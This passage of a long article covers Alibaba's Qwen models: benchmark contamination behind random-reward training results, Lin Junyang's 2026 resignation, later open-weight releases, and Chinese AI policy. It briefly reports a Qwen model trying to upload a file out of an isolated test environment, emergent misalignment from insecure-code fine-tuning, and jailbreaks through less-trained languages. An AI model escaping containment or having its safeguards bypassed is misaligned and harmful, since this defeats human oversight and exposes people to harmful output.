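Wu and colleagues' simpler explanation was that the problems were already in Qwen's training data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete questions. On LiveMathBench, a test published after the model, it completed none of the questions word for word and answered 2% correctly.

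This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data, but it does not mean that the Qwen team cheated. Wu and colleagues point out that the problems and solutions are widely available online, including on GitHub, and are very hard to remove from a large collection of text. They found similar signs in Qwen3.

Next they repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random ones did not, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. The comparison is imperfect because long calculations with decimal answers are quite different from school competition problems, but Shao and colleagues' own results support the same conclusion. On AIME 2025, a competition written after all their models had finished their initial training, the gains from the substitute rewards ranged from −0.4 to 4.5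 points.

Some of the reported improvement may not have been real. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported lower scores for the untrained Qwen models than the Qwen team or independent testers had measured. In several cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when tested properly. Much of the training may only have taught the model to put its answer in the place the test program checked. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's starting score depended heavily on how they presented the question.

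Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that the effect goes beyond Qwen. They found that random rewards also improved a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. In a run without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before the training broke down. A smaller Qwen maths model, which may also have had the test in its training data, did not make similar gains. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gains depend on how strong the model already is on the problems. However, they acknowledge that both the original Llama model and R1 show signs of having had MATH-500 in their training data, so the experiment cannot rule out memorisation as a cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox (2026)* argues that random rewards switch Qwen2.5 from working out answers to retrieving memorised ones.

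These explanations can all be partly true. A model that has memorised a worked solution in Python would show both the coding habit and the inside knowledge, and a badly measured starting score would exaggerate the gain from either. Whichever explanation matters most, a higher MATH-500 score for Qwen2.5 is poor evidence that a new training method teaches reasoning. In the revised 2026 abstract, Shao and colleagues write that such gains can occur without "genuine capability improvements". They recommend testing new methods on several model families and comparing the results with a run that uses meaningless rewards.

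The choice of model can also affect findings that don't involve random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an experiment in which reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score by less than four points, while Llama 3.1 8B's training collapsed at 30%. Testing only Qwen would have suggested that unreliable rewards do little harm.

### Safety

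Safety researchers also use Qwen as a test model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to investigate a finding from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. People can deliberately remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and this work suggests that some may also do so by accident.

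Derivatives can also inherit incomplete safeguards from their base models. Pereira told Thian that most global models get their safety training in English, so people can sometimes get a harmful answer by asking in a Southeast Asian language. AI Singapore has trained a separate model, SEA-Guard, to catch such requests.

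## Lin's resignation and what followed, March to December 2026

Lin handed in his resignation on 3 March 2026, when Qwen was the most common starting point for new models on Hugging Face. He announced it on X shortly after midnight in Beijing: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." His team had released a set of small Qwen3.5 models about a day earlier.

By 4 a.m. the post had more than 5,000 likes and 700 comments, according to a LatePost report that Geopolitechs translated. In most of the comments, people thanked the Qwen team and those who work on open models. Several of Lin's colleagues wrote "Qwen is nothing without its people", adapting what OpenAI's staff had posted when their board fired Sam Altman in 2023.

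Yu Bowen left the same day. He ran post-training, the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason. Hui Binyuan, the head of Qwen's coding models, had gone to Meta in January, and Lin had taken over his work. Lin was still advertising jobs on the coding team a week before he resigned, so he may have decided suddenly.

### The reported causes

Nobody had confirmed a reason for Lin's resignation when Recode China AI discussed possible explanations that week. The reports rely mostly on unnamed insiders and accounts of a staff meeting that Alibaba called for the afternoon of 4 March.

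LatePost and 36Kr both reported that Tongyi Lab planned to reorganise Lin's team, which had handled nearly every step of making a model, from the first training run to release, and covered text, images and code. The lab planned to split the team into groups for pre-training, post-training, image understanding and other work, and to merge these with other groups in the lab. This would have left Lin with less to manage. He had spent a year arguing that these groups should work more closely together.

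The lab had its own reasons for the change. Under Lin, Qwen had moved into image generation, speech and robotics, which other teams in the lab were already working on. According to 36Kr, Qwen had proposed merging with the lab's image and video team, and built its own image model after the plan fell through.

The second reported cause is the arrival of Zhou Hao, a researcher from Google DeepMind. LatePost reported that he would take over Yu's job and report to Zhou Jingren. Recode China AI wrote that Zhou Hao's arrival caused tension and that Lin did not accept the new arrangement easily. Some speculated that Zhou Hao would manage Lin, but 36Kr reported that Alibaba had not yet settled Zhou Hao's role.

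Computing power was also scarce. At the staff meeting, employees asked why outside startups could easily buy capacity from Alibaba Cloud when Alibaba's own model builders did not have enough. Zhou Jingren agreed that resources were tight and attributed the difference to "a variety of historical reasons". In January, Lin had said that his team used most of its share to meet existing commitments, though he did not say that this was why he left.

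The last reported cause is money. LatePost wrote that some people at Alibaba doubted that open models made commercial sense, since customers who can download a model have less reason to pay for access to it. Some executives also called Qwen3.5 a "half-finished product". ByteDance, which kept its main models closed, was competing hard with Alibaba's cloud business. Alibaba had also spent 3 billion yuan promoting its Qwen app over the Lunar New Year without catching up with ByteDance's Doubao. Jia Yangqing, a former Alibaba executive now at Nvidia, suspected friction between open source and business but called this "pure speculation".

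The reorganisation is the best-supported explanation for Lin's resignation. Two outlets described it in similar terms, and Alibaba's head of personnel, Jiang Fang, said at the meeting that the company had communicated it badly. She and her colleagues presented it as an expansion of the team. Commercial pressure may explain why Alibaba wanted to reorganise, but neither LatePost nor 36Kr described an order to publish fewer models. The resignation therefore does not prove that Lin had lost an argument about openness.

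### Did Alibaba keep its models open?

After Lin resigned, Alibaba promised to keep releasing open models. Recode China AI expected it to do so for the time being but to invest less in them. Since then, Alibaba has released many small and medium-sized open models but kept most of its strongest models closed.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, open versions | April | public | Apache 2.0 |
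| Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7 | before August | closed | none |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August | public | large model providers need a commercial agreement |
| Qwen3.8, 27B version | August | public | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August | public | may not qualify as open source under the EU's AI Act |
| Qwen4-Max | November | closed | none |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December | public | Apache 2.0 |

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November through its paid API and its own apps, without releasing the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts it with earlier Qwen flagships. Among the Max models, the contrast holds only for Qwen3.8-Max, the one just before it. That was the first Max model with public weights, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, and Alibaba released them five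 months after Lin left. Qwen3-Max was proprietary in 2025, when Lin was in charge, so Alibaba was already selling its best model and giving away smaller ones well before his departure.

Few individual developers lose much when a model as large as Qwen4-Max stays closed. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, about 33 times as many as the 72B model from 2023, and its weights alone would take up about 1.2 terabytes even at 4-bit precision. The companies that could use them are mostly cloud providers, which would sell access in competition with Alibaba Cloud.

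The Qwen3.8-Max licence covers the same companies, requiring large model providers to sign a commercial agreement. Alibaba has also said it wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. This partly brings back the user threshold in Alibaba's 2023 licence. It looks more like an attempt to protect cloud revenue than a general retreat from open models.

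The August preview, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, gave developers an early look at the design the team planned to use for Qwen4. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, warned that its licence may not qualify for the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models. If it doesn't, a European company building on the preview might have more legal work than with an Apache 2.0 model.

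When the Qwen team launched Qwen4-Max, it said it would open the smaller Qwen4 models. 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported the same day that small and medium sizes would follow one after another. Less than three weeks later, Alibaba published Qwen4-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. According to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), the model works with the main programs for running models on servers, and with llama.cpp, Ollama and MLX on people's own machines. Users can choose between four levels of reasoning effort or turn reasoning off, so one model again answers both with and without reasoning, which the team had split between two models in July 2025.

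The team also kept its links with Hugging Face after Lin resigned. *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) introduced the new generation on the site's blog on 4 December.

A rough count of releases also suggests that Alibaba has kept its promise so far. Recode China AI put the number of open Qwen models at nearly 400 in January. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba claimed more than 460 by mid-August. These totals probably include several versions of the same model, and some of the increase came before Lin resigned.

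### Derivatives and downloads in August 2026

Hugging Face published a report on open models on 14 August. In the passage quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Qwen therefore still had slightly more derivatives than the two American companies combined.

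Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives. It may have used a looser definition, such as counting every model with a Qwen tag. The download figures show a similar gap. Hugging Face recorded 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen in 2026, while Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion. Alibaba's figure may include downloads from ModelScope.

Even the lower download figure warrants caution. Lambert and Brand counted 942 million total Qwen downloads up to March, and Hugging Face then reported more than twice as many for part of a single year. Real growth is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Hugging Face probably covered more models, and it may have included bursts of automated downloading that Lambert and Brand removed from part of their data. Qwen's lead is too large for this to matter much. Google had 418 million downloads in 2026, and Meta had 227 million.

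The growth rate is the figure most relevant to Lin. Hugging Face reported that people added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026. That comes to about 38,000 to 44,500 over 212 days. Subtracting these from the total of 151,448 leaves about 107,000 to 113,000 at the start of January. That fits the 113,000 that Hugging Face reported in March, if it had collected the data early in the year.

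Lin was at Qwen for only the first two of those seven months. If many developers had chosen Qwen because of him, the number of new derivatives should have fallen noticeably after March, but apparently it did not. There could still have been a small effect, because the top of the range is about 17% above the bottom, and additions could have dropped by a tenth in the spring while staying within it. Qwen's share of uploads could also have shrunk if people were uploading more models of every kind, but we can't tell from Hugging Face's total for Qwen alone.

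A bigger problem with using these figures to judge Lin as a technical lead is that people were still building on models his team had made. Qwen2.5 was popular long after its release, and Qwen3.6 came out so soon after he left that much of the work on it must have started under him. The figures are a better test of whether Qwen needed him to talk to developers. They suggest that it could manage without him in that role for at least five months, with a large range of models already out and plenty of tools that supported them. Derivatives of Qwen4 will be better evidence of how well the team builds models without him.

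### Pragmatik Labs

Lin returned to X in August with his own company, Pragmatik Labs. The company is based in Shanghai and works on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, for both "digital and physical worlds". According to *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money* (Dina, 2026), the name comes from pragmatics, the study of how meaning depends on context, which Lin took up on a friend's recommendation while studying linguistics.

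The company's website listed four kinds of work: digital agents for office and industrial tasks, physical agents that act in real surroundings, basic research, and products. The work on physical agents continues something Lin began at Alibaba. In October 2025 he revealed that he had set up a robotics team within Qwen, according to 智东西's *林俊旸官宣AI创企语用科技！腾讯投了，做Agent* (2026). Robotics was one of the areas in which Qwen overlapped with another team in the lab.

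Two venture capital firms, Gaorong Ventures and HSG (formerly Sequoia China), led the investment. Tencent also invested, as did the Shanghai Future Industries Fund, a 10-billion-yuan fund that the city government finances entirely. *林俊旸官宣Pragmatik Labs* (老编聊科技, 2026) cites reports from June that the two lead investors had put in $100 million each and Tencent $20 million. The Information reported a valuation of $2 billion. Investors were paying mostly for Lin and his team, because the company had no public product and no revenue at the time.

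When Lin announced Pragmatik, its website had no model, demonstration or release date. None of its four lines of work was about open models, and he had not yet published any weights there, though he may still do so. But at Qwen he had argued for openness partly because outside developers told his team what was wrong with its models. Pragmatik plans to learn from deploying its own products in real settings, which it can do without letting anyone download a model.

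### How long will Chinese labs stay open?

In March, Recode China AI argued that almost every big American lab had become more closed because it needed to earn back what it spent on computing, and that Chinese labs, not only Alibaba, would face the same choice if competition grew. It saw DeepSeek as the main obstacle to Chinese labs closing their models. A smaller lab gains little by charging for a closed model while DeepSeek gives away a better one.

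On 3 December DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy, including when it might stop releasing its models' weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), published by the business outlet Yicai, describes the policy. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models available only through controlled services. It runs these tests without the safeguards built into its own service, because people who download the weights do not get them.

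If a model is weaker than the best open model in these areas, DeepSeek may publish it after the usual safety checks. If it matches or beats the best open model, DeepSeek has to analyse the risks further and get approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people. If it matches the leading models of any kind, DeepSeek may publish the weights only when the analysis shows a sufficient margin of safety. DeepSeek added that it remained committed to open weights.

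A lab that wants to make the best open model will need the committee's approval for most of its flagships. The strictest rule applies only once DeepSeek catches up with the closed models, which is when an open release would put the most pressure on other labs. It is unclear whether the policy still stands. On 4 December the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) found that the file was no longer on DeepSeek's website (*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026).

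Safety has also become more pressing for Alibaba. In October the AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November, it said it had removed training data that would improve the model's skill at cyberattacks and added training to reduce the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Stan linked these changes to scrutiny of earlier Qwen models. Alibaba did not cite safety as its reason for keeping the weights closed.

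The Next Web argued in August that the Chinese government was a bigger threat to Qwen's lead than its competitors were, because Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover using restricted models abroad but exempt technology already public through open releases or papers. Other open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process.

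Under these rules, developers abroad could keep using the Qwen weights that are already public. A company might need a licence to release a new model that fell under the controls, because the model would not yet be public. The effect would depend on how quickly officials granted licences and how many models the final list covered. ChinaTalk reported that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Alibaba published Qwen4-35B-A3B seven weeks after the draft appeared, so the proposal has not stopped open releases of that size.

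The draft does not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API. If the final version keeps this exemption, a company could sell access to its best model abroad without a licence but might need one to give the weights away. Alibaba already earns money from access to Qwen4-Max, so it would have one more reason to keep such a model closed.
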